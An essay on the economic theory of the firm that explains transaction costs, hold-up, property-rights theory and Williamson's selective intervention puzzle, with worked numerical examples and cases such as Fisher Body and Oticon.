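# Limits on Firm Size: Agency Costs, Coordination and Dispersed Knowledge

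## What a firm is and why its size needs explaining

The theory of the firm is the branch of economics that studies why firms exist, what they do for themselves and what stops them from growing. It is not obvious why no firm has ever absorbed a whole economy. A larger firm can spread the cost of a design, a factory or an advertising campaign over more sales, and a firm that has bought up its rivals can raise its prices. The American economist Frank Knight observed in 1933 that the chance of monopoly gain offers "a powerful incentive to continuous and unlimited expansion of the firm". Some equally powerful force must therefore make firms less efficient as they grow, or competition would disappear. Knight doubted that economists could say much in general about that force, and attributed a good deal of it to historical accident. The British economist Ronald Coase (1937) sought a general explanation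 in *The Nature of the Firm*. Leaving monopoly aside, he asked why one big firm does not carry on all production if a firm can save costs by organizing work itself.

In his Nobel lecture, *The Institutional Structure of Production*, Coase (1991) recalled coming upon the problem as a student. His teacher Arnold Plant thought competition, working through prices, did all the co-ordinating an economy needed. Many Western economists also thought that Lenin's scheme for running Russia as one big factory was impossible. Yet managers in the West ran factories by plan, and some of these factories were extremely large. Such firms should not exist if planning cannot work, but if it can, it is hard to see why it is confined to firms rather than extended to the whole economy.

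### Markets, firms and authority

In a market, people decide for themselves what to buy and sell, and prices guide their decisions. When a part becomes scarce, its price rises, so some buyers switch to a substitute and some producers make more of the part, without anyone directing them. Inside a firm, an employer directs the work. In Coase's example, a workman moves from one department to another because his employer tells him to, not because relative prices have changed.

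Economists call this power to direct workers "authority", and it has limits. Tadelis and Williamson (2011), in *Theories of Firm and Market Organization*, quote Herbert Simon's 1951 definition, under which a worker accepts authority when the boss's decision determines what the worker does, but will generally accept only decisions within a certain range. A shop assistant will move to another counter when told to, but may refuse to paint the manager's house. Coase described the employment contract in a similar way, as settling the pay and the limits of what the employer may ask and leaving the rest open.

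People accept this arrangement because using a market has transaction costs. A buyer has to find a trading partner, find out prices, negotiate, draw up a contract, inspect what arrives and settle any dispute. A firm still uses contracts, but a single employment contract replaces the many bargains that each worker would otherwise have to make with the others. An employment contract is also better suited to an uncertain future. Someone who needs help for the next two years cannot list every task in advance, so the two sides agree on an outline and the employer fills in the details later. Coase thought this mattered much more for labour than for goods, since a buyer of goods can usually state the main items in advance.

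Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921) gave a different explanation of why firms exist, tracing them to uncertainty and to differences in judgement and confidence. When nobody knows what customers will want, the venturesome guarantee the timid a fixed income, keep whatever is left over, and insist in return on directing the work. Coase replied that people can guarantee a payment without directing the work, as a customer does when paying a contractor an agreed sum for a finished job. People with superior judgement can also profit from it without employing anyone, by selling advice or buying goods for future delivery. The reply seems right as far as it goes. Knight explained who bears the risk inside a firm, but left it unclear why ordinary contracts could not achieve the same result.

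### Size and boundary

A firm's boundary is the line between what it does itself and what it buys from others. Its size, in Coase's sense, is the number of transactions it organizes internally that could have gone through a market. Sales and headcount, the usual measures, are only rough substitutes. Tadelis and Williamson point out that large companies employ their own lawyers and hire law firms for other work, so legal work falls on both sides of the boundary. In the early 2000s, many large firms outsourced their computer services. Their boundaries moved inward, though a carmaker that did this might have sold as many cars as before.

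A theory of the boundary between firms and markets does not necessarily explain firm size. Suppose that some transactions are always cheaper in the market and others are always cheaper inside a firm, whatever the firm's size. Coase saw that this would explain why markets survive but not why there is more than one firm. A single firm could run every activity that suits internal direction and leave the rest to the market. Explaining why there are many firms requires some disadvantage that increases as a firm grows.

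Production costs alone do not explain what limits a firm's size. Economies of scale exist where the cost per unit falls as output of a product rises, and economies of scope where making several products together costs less than making them separately. Both favour large firms. The cost per unit may eventually rise, which is a diseconomy of scale, but Coase showed that this does not cap the firm's size, because the firm can take up another product. He pictured a town with industries arranged around it in rings. An entrepreneur who starts in one ring and expands along it has to manage increasingly distant work, until it becomes cheaper to add a different industry closer to home in a neighbouring ring. The firm then keeps growing in several products at once.

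The lower costs of a specialist with many customers also do not explain why a firm buys its screws instead of making them. Williamson (2009), in *The limits of firms*, a chapter that dates from 1985, argues that the firm could buy the specialist and instruct it to go on serving all those customers. The economies of scale would survive the merger, so whatever limits the firm must lie in the cost of running things under one owner.

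### Coase's marginal rule

Coase argued that a firm expands until organizing one more transaction internally costs as much as carrying it out in the open market, or as much as another firm would spend on organizing it. For growth to stop, the internal cost has to rise with size, and Coase gave three reasons why it might. Management may become less effective as the firm grows, so that each additional transaction takes more effort to organize. The entrepreneur may more often fail to put people and machines where they are worth most. And the firm may have to pay more for labor and other inputs, for instance because able people would rather run a small business of their own than a department of a large one.

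Coase found it hard to say whether less effective management or more expensive inputs did more to limit firm size. He expected organizing costs and mistakes to increase with the distance between transactions, their variety, and the likelihood of price changes. Distance and variety tend to increase as a firm grows, because its new transactions are often in different places or of a different kind.

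To illustrate the rule with invented numbers, suppose that every market transaction costs 5, and that the *n*th transaction a firm organizes internally costs 2 + 0.01*n*. The first internal transaction costs 2.01. The three-hundredth costs 5, the same as in the market, and the firm stops there because the next would cost 5.01. Organizing all 300 internally costs 1,051.50, against 1,500 in the market, a saving of 448.50. If the firm continued to 600, it would lose 451.50 on the additional transactions, slightly more than it saved on the first 300.

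Write *m* for the market cost, *a* for the starting level of the inside cost and *b* for its slope, meaning the amount by which it rises with each transaction. The limit is then

*n* = (*m* − *a*) / *b*

Halving the slope to 0.005 raises the limit from 300 to 600, while halving the starting cost from 2 to 1 raises it only to 400. A slope of zero removes the limit altogether, because each internal transaction would cost 2 however many the firm already had, and under the rule the firm could keep expanding until it took in the whole economy. The same would be true even if management cost 4.90 a transaction, as long as that cost never rose. An explanation of the limit on firm size therefore has to show why management becomes more expensive as a firm grows, which is a different question from why it is expensive.

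The limit depends just as much on the cost of using the market. Coase listed the telephone and the telegraph among the changes that enlarge firms, since they make distant work easier to direct. In a footnote he added that most inventions also make it cheaper to deal with outsiders, and that the telephone would make firms smaller if it cut market costs by more than it cut organizing costs. In the example, if a new device halved the slope and also lowered the market cost from 5 to 3.50, the limit would be back at 300.

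Two firms may trade with each other even though either could organize that one transaction for less than it costs in the market. Coase's explanation is that the buyer cannot take over the transaction without also taking over all the supplier's stages of production, which it would probably run at a higher cost than the supplier does. In the example, two firms with 300 transactions each spend a total of 2,103 on organizing, while one firm with 600 spends 3,003. A merger would therefore have to save more than 900 on dealings between the two firms to be worthwhile. This arithmetic assumes that the merged firm must manage everything as a single unit. Williamson's version of the puzzle is why the merged firm could not keep both managements in place, and so do everything the small firms did and more.

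### The charge that the rule is empty

A standard objection is that Coase's rule is true by definition, because any firm size fits it once the size is known. If a firm stops at 300 transactions, its inside cost must have met the market cost there. If its neighbour stops at 450, the neighbour's costs must rise more slowly. Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz wrote in 1972 that the proposition was difficult "to disagree with or to refute". Tadelis and Williamson quote them and call the broad notion of transaction cost tautological. They add that the theory makes firm size depend partly on entrepreneurs' talent for keeping such costs down, and that nobody can measure this talent independently.

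In his 1991 lecture, Coase largely accepted Williamson's criticism that he had never said which factors determine whether a transaction takes place within a firm or on the market, and that this had made his paper hard to build on.

The charge goes a little too far. Coase noted in 1937 that a sales tax applies to market transactions but not to the same transactions inside a firm, so it should make existing firms larger. Researchers could look for that effect without measuring anyone's talent. (In the example, a tax of 1 per market transaction would raise the limit from 300 to 400.) But the tax changes only the cost of using the market. The rule predicts very little about the cost inside the firm until someone specifies what makes that cost rise.

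Later economists tried to explain what limits a firm's size, or to specify the costs of using the market more exactly, and each school focused on a different cost. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, list transaction costs, property rights, agency problems, bureaucracy, the cost of information, the difficulty of transferring knowledge and the limits on how many capabilities a firm can maintain. They describe these as overlapping refinements of the older idea that co-ordination gets harder as a firm grows.

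### Three families of cause

Three causes account for much of that list. People inside a firm have conflicting interests, their attention and ability to communicate are limited, and the centre may lack some of the knowledge or prices needed to make good decisions.

A chain of 400 shops might end the winter with one stockroom full of unsold coats for several reasons. The shop's manager may earn a bonus for keeping the shelves full, and so have gained from an order that lost the chain money. That loss, together with whatever the chain spends on watching its managers, is an agency cost, which arises because the manager and the owners want different things. Or the manager may have loyally warned head office in October, but her warning lay among 399 other reports until it was too late. The loss would then come from head office's limited attention rather than from conflicting aims. Or she may have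 sent no warning because she could not have put her feel for what people in that town would wear into a report. Economists call this local knowledge. The chain may also have moved coats between shops by instruction, so that no shop bid for them and no price showed where they were worth most.

These cases call for different remedies. If staff wanted exactly what the owners wanted, the problem with the bonus would disappear, but the October warning would still go unread. More readers, or faster ones, would catch the warning but still not learn what the manager couldn't express. This difference matters for Hadfield and Koh's suggestion that the obstacles to unlimited growth "seem intrinsic to humans but not to AI". One of their reasons concerns interests: designers may be able to build AI agents with no inclination to shirk. The other concerns communication: such agents can exchange information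 almost instantly. Hadfield and Koh treat unspoken knowledge as a result of how slowly humans communicate. If they are right, faster communication could convey some of it. A price that nobody has bid is a harder case, because there is no information to send yet.

In real firms the causes mix. Coase's entrepreneur may put resources to the wrong use because subordinates hid bad news, because he had no time to hear it, or because nobody knew it. One of Coase's reasons fits none of the three families well. Some able people prefer independence, so a large firm has to pay more for its managers even if everyone inside it is honest, attentive and well informed.

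## Asset ownership and the risk of exploitation by a trading partner

Coase did not say which transactions are expensive to leave to the market. In the 1970s, Williamson and several other economists argued that the market works badly when a firm has to invest in something that would be worth much less to anyone except its current trading partner. Once the firm has invested, the partner can demand better terms, and the firm has little choice but to agree.

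### Incomplete contracts and hold-up

A contract may not prevent exploitation by a trading partner, because contracts are incomplete, meaning that they do not settle what each side must do in every situation. Nobody can foresee every situation, describing even the foreseeable ones takes time and legal help, and a court may be unable to tell good work from bad. Incomplete contracts do little harm when both sides can easily go elsewhere. If a flour mill raises its price, for example, a baker can buy from another mill. The harm is greater when there is asset specificity, meaning that a machine, site or skill is worth more in one relationship than in any other.

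Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, gave the example of a printer who installs a press for a publisher. The publisher agrees to pay $5,500 a day. The press costs $1,500 a day to run and another $4,000 a day to pay off, so the printer just breaks even. Once the press is installed, it would earn only $1,000 a day if he moved it, and the only other publisher nearby would pay at most $3,500. The first publisher can now claim that business is bad and offer slightly more than $3,500. The printer is better off accepting, though he loses almost $2,000 a day. Without the second publisher, the offer could fall to about $2,500, just enough to cover the running costs and match what the press would earn elsewhere.

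Economists call it hold-up when one firm uses a partner's dependence to demand better terms after the partner has invested. Competition at the outset does not prevent it, because although dozens of printers may have bid for the work, only one has since installed a press for it. The printer can also hold up the publisher by threatening to stop the press on a day when the publisher has no other way to print the newspaper. Even if the contract plainly forbids this, a court would rule long after that day's edition was due.

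The waste comes from what the publisher and the printer do to protect themselves, since a lower price for printing only moves money from one to the other. The publisher may keep a standby press or larger stocks of supplies, and the printer may choose a less suitable press that is easier to move. They also forgo some investments that would have benefited both.

### Why hold-up favours merger

If the publisher owns the press, there is no separate press owner to renegotiate the price with. Klein and colleagues compared this solution with long contracts enforced by courts or arbitrators, and with reliance on reputation. Under the reputation approach, one firm pays the other somewhat more than its costs, so that the other would lose more in future business than it could gain by cheating once. Both alternatives become more expensive as the sum at stake grows, whereas Klein and colleagues assumed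 that the cost of running an asset inside a firm does not depend on how specific the asset is. The case for merger is therefore stronger when the asset is more specific.

Ownership patterns in several industries fit this. Newspaper publishers generally own their presses, while book publishers generally do not, because printing a book can be delayed and presses all over the country can do it. Oil producers and refiners often own pipelines jointly, because a pipeline connects particular wells to particular refineries. They have much less reason to own tankers, which can carry oil for anybody.

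However, the hold-up argument relies heavily on its assumption about internal costs. The assumption helps predict which transactions a firm will take over, but does not explain the cost of managing them. A firm that depended on a thousand suppliers would have a reason to buy all of them, and the argument does not explain what would limit the number it buys.

Merger also cannot prevent some hold-ups. Klein and colleagues imagined a peach grower who has already spent $300,000 on a crop that will sell for $400,000, and who expects to spend another $50,000 on picking and shipping. At harvest time the pickers' union demands $390,000. The grower would keep only $5,000 after paying $5,000 for transport, but would get nothing if the fruit rotted. Buying more land or trucks would not help, because the grower depends on the pickers, whom nobody can own.

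### The dispute over Fisher Body

The most famous example of hold-up concerns General Motors and Fisher Body, which supplied it with car bodies. According to Klein and colleagues, the two signed a ten-year contract in 1919, when the industry was starting to replace open wooden bodies with closed metal ones, which required specialized stamping machines. General Motors promised to buy substantially all its closed bodies from Fisher, so that it could not threaten to switch suppliers once Fisher had paid for the machines.

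That promise put General Motors at risk of exploitation by Fisher. The contract therefore set the price at cost plus 17.6 percent, excluding interest on capital from cost. It also barred Fisher from charging General Motors more than other carmakers for similar bodies, and provided for arbitration. Demand for closed cars then rose sharply, and by 1924 they made up more than 65 percent of General Motors' output. Fisher was producing far more from each dollar of capital, and General Motors thought the price was too high. Fisher also refused to build its plants next to General Motors' assembly plants, which would have cut costs but made Fisher more dependent on a single customer. General Motors bought the rest of Fisher in 1926.

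General Motors had already bought 60 percent of Fisher in 1919, before it bought the rest. Klein and colleagues mentioned this in a footnote and replied that the Fisher brothers had kept complete control of the business. The majority stake still makes it harder to treat the two companies as independent firms.

Klein (1988), in *Vertical Integration as Organizational Ownership*, returned to the Fisher Body case and described the earlier work on hold-up as an extension of Coase's. Coase rejected that description. In *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors* (2000), he argued that no hold-up had occurred and that Fisher had put its body plants close to General Motors' assembly plants. He had earlier pointed out that A. O. Smith supplied General Motors with car frames for many years, using highly specialized equipment, without a merger. Klein continued to defend a hold-up explanation.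 Fisher Body gives the theory less support than its fame suggests, though a single disputed merger cannot settle whether hold-up matters in general.

### What an owner gains and a former owner loses

Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, found a gap in the argument for merger. The hold-up account explains why two independent firms might exploit each other, but not why they would stop after one bought the other, since the printer who sells his press and becomes an employee is as self-interested as before.

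Grossman and Hart argued that buying an asset changes who decides how it is used in situations the contract doesn't cover. Suppose a publisher orders a fixed number of copies of a book, the book sells well, and the contract does not mention a second printing. Whoever owns the press decides whether to print more. Grossman and Hart called this power residual control rights, and they defined a firm as the assets over which it holds them. One party can acquire these rights only if another gives them up. The buyer also cannot credibly promise never to use them, since nobody can list them in advance.

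Grossman and Hart illustrated this with a power station built beside a coal mine. The station's boiler works badly with impure coal, but when the power company and the mining company sign their contract, nobody knows which impurity will cause trouble, and it later turns out to be ash. If the power company owns the mine, it can order the miners to dig where the coal contains less ash, whereas if the mining company owns the station, it can have the boiler altered to burn the coal the mine already produces.

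By this time both sides know what the problem is, so they can bargain and agree on the cheaper solution regardless of who owns which assets. Ownership affects how much one side pays the other, because it determines how well each would do if the talks failed. Both managers can foresee this bargaining years earlier, when they decide how much effort to put into the relationship, and a manager who expects to bargain from a weak position will put in less.

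### A worked example

Suppose the two managers can each make an investment too complicated for a contract to describe, such as learning how best to use the other's equipment. Each investment adds 100 to the joint value of the business if the managers later co-operate. If they do not, its value depends on what the manager who made it owns. It is worth 80 to a manager who owns both the station and the mine, 40 to one who owns only one of them, and nothing to one who owns neither.

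The managers bargain after they invest. Each receives what the investment would have been worth without a deal, plus half the value the deal adds. A manager who owns one asset therefore gets 40 plus half of the remaining 60, or 70. A manager who owns both gets 90, and one who owns neither gets 50. Each manager invests only if this return exceeds the cost, even though the investment is worth 100 to the two together.

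| Who owns what | Return to station manager | Return to mine manager | Joint gain if each investment costs 60 | Joint gain if the station's costs 80 and the mine's 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each owns one | 70 | 70 | 80 | 60 |
| Station manager owns both | 90 | 50 | 40 | 80 |
| Mine manager owns both | 50 | 90 | 40 | 60 |

When each investment costs 60, separate ownership is best because both managers invest, for a joint gain of 80. If either firm buys the other, the manager who no longer owns anything expects only 50 from investing and so does not invest, which cuts the joint gain to 40.

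In the last column the mine manager invests under every arrangement, because her investment costs only 40. The station manager's investment costs 80, and he will make it only if he owns both assets. The station should therefore buy the mine, since neither manager's investment would change if the mine bought the station. A merger may be worthwhile even if it stops one side from investing. If the station's investment were ten times as valuable, adding 1,000 at a cost of 800, the station should buy the mine even if that meant losing the mine manager's smaller contribution.

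Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, derived two general rules, and small changes to the example give the same rules. First, assets that are useless without each other should have the same owner. If the station and the mine are each worth nothing without the other, a manager who owns only one has no fallback and expects a return of 50. Giving both assets to one manager raises that manager's return to 90 and leaves the other's at 50, so neither manager's incentive weakens. Second, assets that add nothing to each other should have separate owners. If owning the mine does not improve the station manager's fallback, his return stays at 70 after he buys it, while the mine manager's falls from 70 to 50.

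These results depend on both managers underinvesting when their bargaining position is weak. In Grossman and Hart's model, an owner can also invest too much, because ownership makes the investment worth more to the owner than to the two parties together. Ownership would not matter if the managers could fix their later decisions in advance by contract. The theory applies where important effort is hard to describe and prove.

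In 1978, Klein and colleagues treated hold-up as a defect of markets that merger could cure. Holmström, in *Grossman-Hart (1986) as a Theory of Markets*, argues instead that hold-up power, the ability to refuse a deal and go elsewhere, is the main virtue of markets because it gives independent owners a reason to invest. On this view, the drawback of a merger is that it takes that power away from one of them.

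### What systematic tests find

Studies of many transactions give the hold-up account better support than Fisher Body does. Kirk Monteverde and David Teece reported in 1982 that Ford and General Motors were more likely to make a component themselves if it took more engineering effort to develop. Monteverde and Teece treated this effort as a sign of know-how that would be hard to transfer to another supplier. Francine Lafontaine and Margaret Slade reviewed the later evidence in *Vertical Integration and Firm Boundaries* (2007) and found that specific investments usually went together with integration across many industries and measures.

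The direction of causation is less certain. Klein and colleagues noted that firms choose how specific to make their investments, partly in response to the cost of contracting. A carmaker that already owns its body plant can safely fill it with machines that fit only its own models. Some of the correlation may therefore arise because ownership leads to specific assets.

The hold-up account and the property-rights theory make different predictions, so evidence for the first doesn't necessarily support the second. The hold-up account predicts more mergers whenever a large sum is open to hold-up, whichever side has invested, while the property-rights theory predicts that the effect depends on whose investment matters more. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues tested this in *Vertical Integration and Technology* (2010) with data on British manufacturing. Firms were more likely to own their suppliers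 where the buying industry was technology-intensive, and less likely where the supplying industry was. Grossman and Hart's theory predicts this pattern, provided that technology intensity is a fair measure of how much each side's investment matters.

Grossman and Hart offered evidence from American insurance, where the asset is the list of clients. Only an agent who owns the list can move clients to another insurer. Property and casualty policies are usually short-term, so renewals depend heavily on how well the agent looks after the client. Life insurance customers switch less often. The theory therefore predicts that agents will own the list more often in property and casualty insurance. Agents who owned their lists generated about 65 percent of property and casualty premiums and about 12 percent of life insurance premiums.

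The gap is large, but it comes from an industry that Grossman and Hart chose as an illustration. Howard Marvel had offered a rival explanation, that insurers who advertise heavily need to stop agents from passing the resulting customers on to cheaper competitors. Grossman and Hart replied that this does not explain why life insurance differs so much from property insurance.

### Employees who own nothing

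In the worked example, everybody who makes an important decision could own an asset. Most people in a large company own none of its assets, and would own none whichever company employed them. Hart and Moore extended the theory to such people with the example of a chef on a luxury yacht. The chef can learn, at a cost of 100, a style of cooking that only one customer wants, a tycoon who values it at 240. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef will later have to reach agreement with both the skipper and the tycoon. He expects a third of the 240, which is 80, so he does not learn because that is less than the cost. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the skipper can be replaced, so the chef bargains only with the tycoon. He then expects half, which is 120, and learns. Who owns the yacht therefore affects the chef's decision, even though he owns nothing in either case.

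Asset ownership also helps to explain an employer's authority. Alchian and Demsetz had objected that an employer can only dismiss a disobedient worker, much as a customer can stop using a grocer. Hart and Moore replied that an employer can dismiss one worker and keep the assets and everyone else, while a dissatisfied customer can only drop the whole shop. The grocer's assistant therefore has more reason to please the shop's owner than its customers. Moore (1991) argued more generally in *The Firm as a Collection of Assets* that nobody can buy another person's skills, so one person influences another by controlling physical assets.

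The theory explains large companies less well. Holmström (1999) objected in *The Firm as a Subeconomy* that Hart and Moore's model, taken literally, explains why individuals own assets but not why firms do. In a company with many shareholders, the machines belong to the company, and the shareholders leave control to a board. The chief executive may own very little of the business, and the head of a factory may own none of it.

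In Hart and Moore's model, buying a firm can weaken the incentives of its former boss, and also those of its workers if they cannot do without that boss. But when one large company buys another, the acquired company's managers are usually already employees, so they have no ownership to lose. Taken literally, the theory implies that such a merger has little or no downside, although mergers of this kind create some of the largest firms.

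Holmström suggested two reasons why firms, rather than their workers, own most of the assets. The first is Hart and Moore's rule that assets that depend on each other should have a single owner. The second is that putting all the assets under one authority gives those in charge the most freedom to design the organization, while workers can still protect themselves by leaving. These are good reasons for a firm to own its machines, but they don't limit how many it should own.

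Hart and Moore claimed that their theory could explain such a limit. A firm gains at first by bringing together assets that depend on each other, and later loses as it adds managers whose work has little to do with the rest. This predicts that a firm will stop growing when it runs out of related assets, whatever its size. A national railway could add thousands of miles of connected track without reaching the limit, while a small firm that owned a bakery and a quarry would already have passed it. Coase's rule instead requires a cost that rises as the firm takes on more transactions.

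The model also leaves out much of what managers do. Hart and Moore acknowledged that it could not explain delegation or hierarchy, and that an employer in it never has to tell an employee what to do, because the employee works it out alone. A later model by Hart and Holmstrom (2002) partly includes ordinary staff. In it, a merged firm considers how its units affect one another but gives too little weight to the private benefits of its managers and workers, so people who own no assets can lose from a merger. This would limit a firm's size only if the neglect got worse as the firm grew, which the trade-off alone does not imply.

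## Why a large firm cannot simply copy the market inside itself

A manager who sells his business and stays on to run it has less reason to invest in it than he had as its owner. The buyer could try to restore that incentive by promising him that he will keep his unit's profit and run it as before, and that headquarters will interfere only when this makes the whole firm better off. If buyers could make such promises believable, a merger would not weaken incentives, and one firm could keep buying others indefinitely.

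### The puzzle of selective intervention

Williamson (1985), in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, called this policy selective intervention and used it to pose a puzzle with two premises:

1. A merged firm can leave each unit to run exactly as it ran when it was independent.
2. Headquarters can limit its interventions to cases where it expects them to raise total value.

If a merged firm could run its units as before and have headquarters step in only where this helps, it would never do worse than separate firms and would sometimes do better. Mergers would then always pay, whether between rivals, between a firm and its supplier, or between unrelated businesses, which could at least save a little by pooling their cash. Firms would keep merging until one ran everything. Since this has not happened, at least one of the argument's assumptions must be false.

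Several older explanations of firm size fail to solve this puzzle. Knight argued that nobody could manage a business of indefinite size in an uncertain world. Williamson replied that merging two firms does not add to the uncertainty they face, and that the old managements can go on making most of the decisions. His own 1967 theory held that firm size is limited because information decays as it passes through layers of management. He gave it up on the same ground, since it assumes that headquarters runs everything.

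Williamson argues that headquarters cannot credibly promise to intervene only for the common good. After the merger it can intervene for any reason, and it judges its own reasons. The unit's manager knows this and adjusts his behaviour from the start, so the unit no longer runs as it did when it was independent, even if headquarters never intervenes.

Crémer (2010), in *Solving the “Selective Intervention” Puzzle*, distinguishes whether an owner could intervene only occasionally and lightly from whether the owner could reproduce the results of separate firms. If the owner could reproduce those results but not limit intervention in this way, a merger might bring no benefit but would do no harm. A merger can leave both businesses worse off when the owner cannot reproduce them.

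### How the promise breaks down

Williamson imagined a buyer who acquires a supplier from its owner-manager, keeps him on and tries to preserve his incentives. They agree on a price for the assets and a formula for the transfer price, the price one division charges another. The manager keeps what his division earns after costs. Economists call such rewards high-powered incentives because they give a person most of the gain from his own effort, as ownership does. The manager carries on as before, except that he must accept any change the buyer orders or lose his job.

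However, the manager no longer owns the machines, so he can raise his income by running them hard and leaving the repairs to his successor. The buyer can set maintenance rules and send inspectors, but this adds a cost, because a supplier who owns his machines maintains them without inspection. Concern for his reputation may restrain the manager, though not if he can make enough money before he leaves.

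The manager also risks losing profit to the buyer. No formula can anticipate every change in costs, so somebody has to reset the transfer price from time to time. If the buyer sets it too low, the manager cannot withdraw the equipment as an independent supplier could, and the buyer can move him to another job if he objects. The buyer also controls the accounting rules. It can charge the division more for depreciation (the yearly allowance for wear on its machines) or for a share of head-office costs, which reduces his profit without openly breaking the agreement. Williamson concluded that a seller in this position should demand the full value of the business at the outset and heavily discount any promise of later profits.

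Large firms also weaken rewards for innovation in a different way. Suppose the buying division suggests a new process and the supply division pays to develop it. If the process succeeds, an independent supplier can refuse to share the gain with its customer. A supply division inside the firm would find it harder to refuse, because the buying division contributed and a wide gap in pay between colleagues causes resentment. If the process fails, the supply division will ask its colleagues to share the loss, and they will probably agree. Sharing may be fair in both cases, but it leaves the supply division's manager with less of the gain or loss from his own decisions. Even a scrupulous headquarters would find it hard to reassure him, because it cannot easily prove that it has not adjusted the accounts.

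Firms also tend to forgive poor performance. An independent supplier usually has to absorb its own cost overruns, and fear of this makes it work exceptionally hard. A division can instead explain an overrun to headquarters, which can examine the books and will often accept a reasonable explanation. Such patience makes sense where two divisions depend on each other's special equipment. But Williamson argued that a firm cannot be patient with those divisions and strict with one whose work any outsider could do. Employees expect the same due process throughout the firm, and some take advantage of it by doing the minimum.

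For these reasons the buyer will probably give up on copying the market and pay the manager a salary, reviewing his decisions and auditing his costs. The manager then has little to gain from wearing out the machines and less to fear from the accountants, and he will accept changes of plan more readily, but he has less reason to work hard.

Williamson thought that managers at headquarters regularly overrate their ability to handle complex problems, so they will sometimes intervene in the sincere but mistaken belief that it will help. He recommended that firms restrain themselves in advance, as Odysseus did when he had his crew tie him to the mast before he could hear the Sirens. A firm that knows it will be tempted to meddle should refuse any merger that promises only small benefits.

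### A worked example

Suppose a manager can make an effort that costs him 60 and raises his unit's profit by 100. As an independent owner he keeps the 100, so he makes the effort and gains 40. A larger firm then buys the unit and promises him all of this extra profit. The firm also expects to gain 30 by co-ordinating the unit with its other work. If the firm kept its promise, the two sides would together gain 70.

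After the merger, however, headquarters can shift 50 of the extra profit to another division by cutting the transfer price. The manager foresees this and does not make the effort, because it would cost him 60 and bring him only 50. The merger therefore loses the surplus of 40 and gains only 30 from co-ordination, leaving the two sides 10 worse off. Without the effort there is no extra profit to shift, so headquarters does not collect the 50 either and would be better off without the power to shift profit.

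A weaker power would do less damage. If headquarters could shift only 30, the manager would still receive 70 and make the effort. A merger would also be worthwhile if its co-ordination gain exceeded 40, even if the manager made no effort.

Headquarters could instead pay the manager for his effort and check that he makes it. If checking costs 15, the effort yields 25 after all costs. The co-ordination gain raises the total to 55, compared with 40 without a merger. The merger is worthwhile because the firm has replaced the market's incentives with supervision instead of copying them.

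### Why courts rarely help and reputation sometimes does

A supplier can sue a customer who pays less than the contract price, but a division cannot easily sue its own headquarters. Williamson allowed that courts might protect a division's claims over prices and costs, but he thought this would be a highly imperfect and costly method, and he doubted that courts would concern themselves with a firm's internal supply decisions. A court might well enforce a manager's personal contract that ties his bonus to his division's profit, but the firm's own accounting rules would still help determine how much profit the division reported.

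Baker, Gibbons and Murphy argue in *Informal Authority in Organizations* (1999) that formal authority exists only at the top of a firm, because a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision. A boss can still delegate informally through a relational contract, an understanding that both sides keep because they value their future dealings.

Foss (2001), in *Selective Intervention and Internal Hybrids*, uses this idea to explain how delegation might survive. If a boss promises to approve every project a subordinate proposes, the subordinate searches harder for ideas, and the benefit may outweigh the losses from approving some bad ones. But vetoing a project that the boss can see is bad would save money at once, though the subordinate would then trust the boss less. Whether the promise lasts depends on how much the boss values the future and how many vetoes the subordinate will forgive.

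In the worked example, suppose the same choice comes up every year, and headquarters and the manager agree that headquarters will take 20 of the 100. If headquarters takes 50 instead, it gains 30 once, but the manager never makes the effort again and headquarters loses 20 in every later year. At an interest rate of 10 percent, those later payments are worth 200 today, so headquarters keeps to the agreement.

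One year, however, the manager has an idea that raises profit by 1,000. Headquarters agreed to take 200 but could take 500. The extra 300 is worth more to it than the manager's future co-operation, so it breaks its promise. Reputation therefore protects the manager's share of ordinary profits better than the share of exceptional ones. This is a serious weakness if Williamson was right that merged firms lose most where innovation matters.

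Williamson cited the economist Branko Horvat's report of a similar incident in a socialist enterprise. A computer centre could not cover its costs, so the enterprise's council offered the staff a share of any improvement. An exceptionally able new manager produced a large surplus. The council then cancelled the scheme, explaining that it had not known the centre could do so well and that it could not let the centre's staff earn more than everyone else. The centre went back to making losses.

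Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (2001) go further in *Bringing the Market Inside the Firm?*, arguing that a firm cannot reproduce the payoffs of a market transaction if a contract cannot cover some part of it. They note that this would be trivial if firms could use only court-enforceable contracts. The worked example suggests why reputation does not remove the difficulty. If the manager kept the full 100, as an owner would, headquarters would gain nothing from his effort and so would lose nothing by breaking its promise. Headquarters has a reason to keep its promise only if it pays him less than the market would.

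Reputation does not always favour separate firms, though. In *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm* (2001), Baker, Gibbons and Murphy show that a merger changes each side's temptation to break an informal promise. In some cases, two businesses may therefore trust each other more easily under one owner.

### Firms that promised autonomy

Some New England manufacturers tried to combine ownership with high-powered incentives around 1900. Under a system called inside contracting, the firm supplied floor space, machinery and materials, while a contractor hired his own workers and received an agreed price for each piece. Williamson found most of the problems he had predicted. Contractors neglected the equipment and delayed improvements until they had settled their next contract. When owners thought a contractor earned too much, they sought better terms for themselves at the next renewal.

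In late 1980, the American conglomerate Tenneco bought Houston Oil and Minerals, an aggressive oil explorer with 1,200 employees. Tenneco agreed to run the company as an independent subsidiary and offered its staff special pay and bonuses. But Tenneco had almost 100,000 employees, and one of its vice presidents said it had to "ensure internal equity" by applying the same standard of pay to everyone. By October 1981, the subsidiary had lost 34 percent of its management and 25 percent of its exploration staff. Smaller producers had offered the departing employees stock options and a share of the oil they found.

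Foss studied a more radical experiment at Oticon, a Danish hearing-aid maker whose market share had fallen from 15 percent in 1979 to 7 percent by the end of 1987. In August 1991 its chief executive, Lars Kolind, replaced most of the hierarchy at headquarters with what he called the spaghetti organization. Any employee could propose a project and choose which projects to join. Project leaders competed for staff and negotiated pay with them. A committee of Kolind and three other managers approved the projects and reviewed them every three months.

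Oticon halved its product development time, and its profit margin rose from 1.8 percent in 1991 to 17.9 percent in 1994. But the committee kept halting projects it had approved, or changing who worked on them. It made no general written plans, since these would soon have been out of date, and intervened directly instead. Kolind had encouraged employees to think of Oticon as something like a free market, and their frustration grew. In 1995, at a meeting billed as "Take shots at top management!", they complained that projects stopped for no apparent reason. From 1996 Oticon restored several layers of management, examined projects more carefully before approving them, and adopted a policy of completing them.

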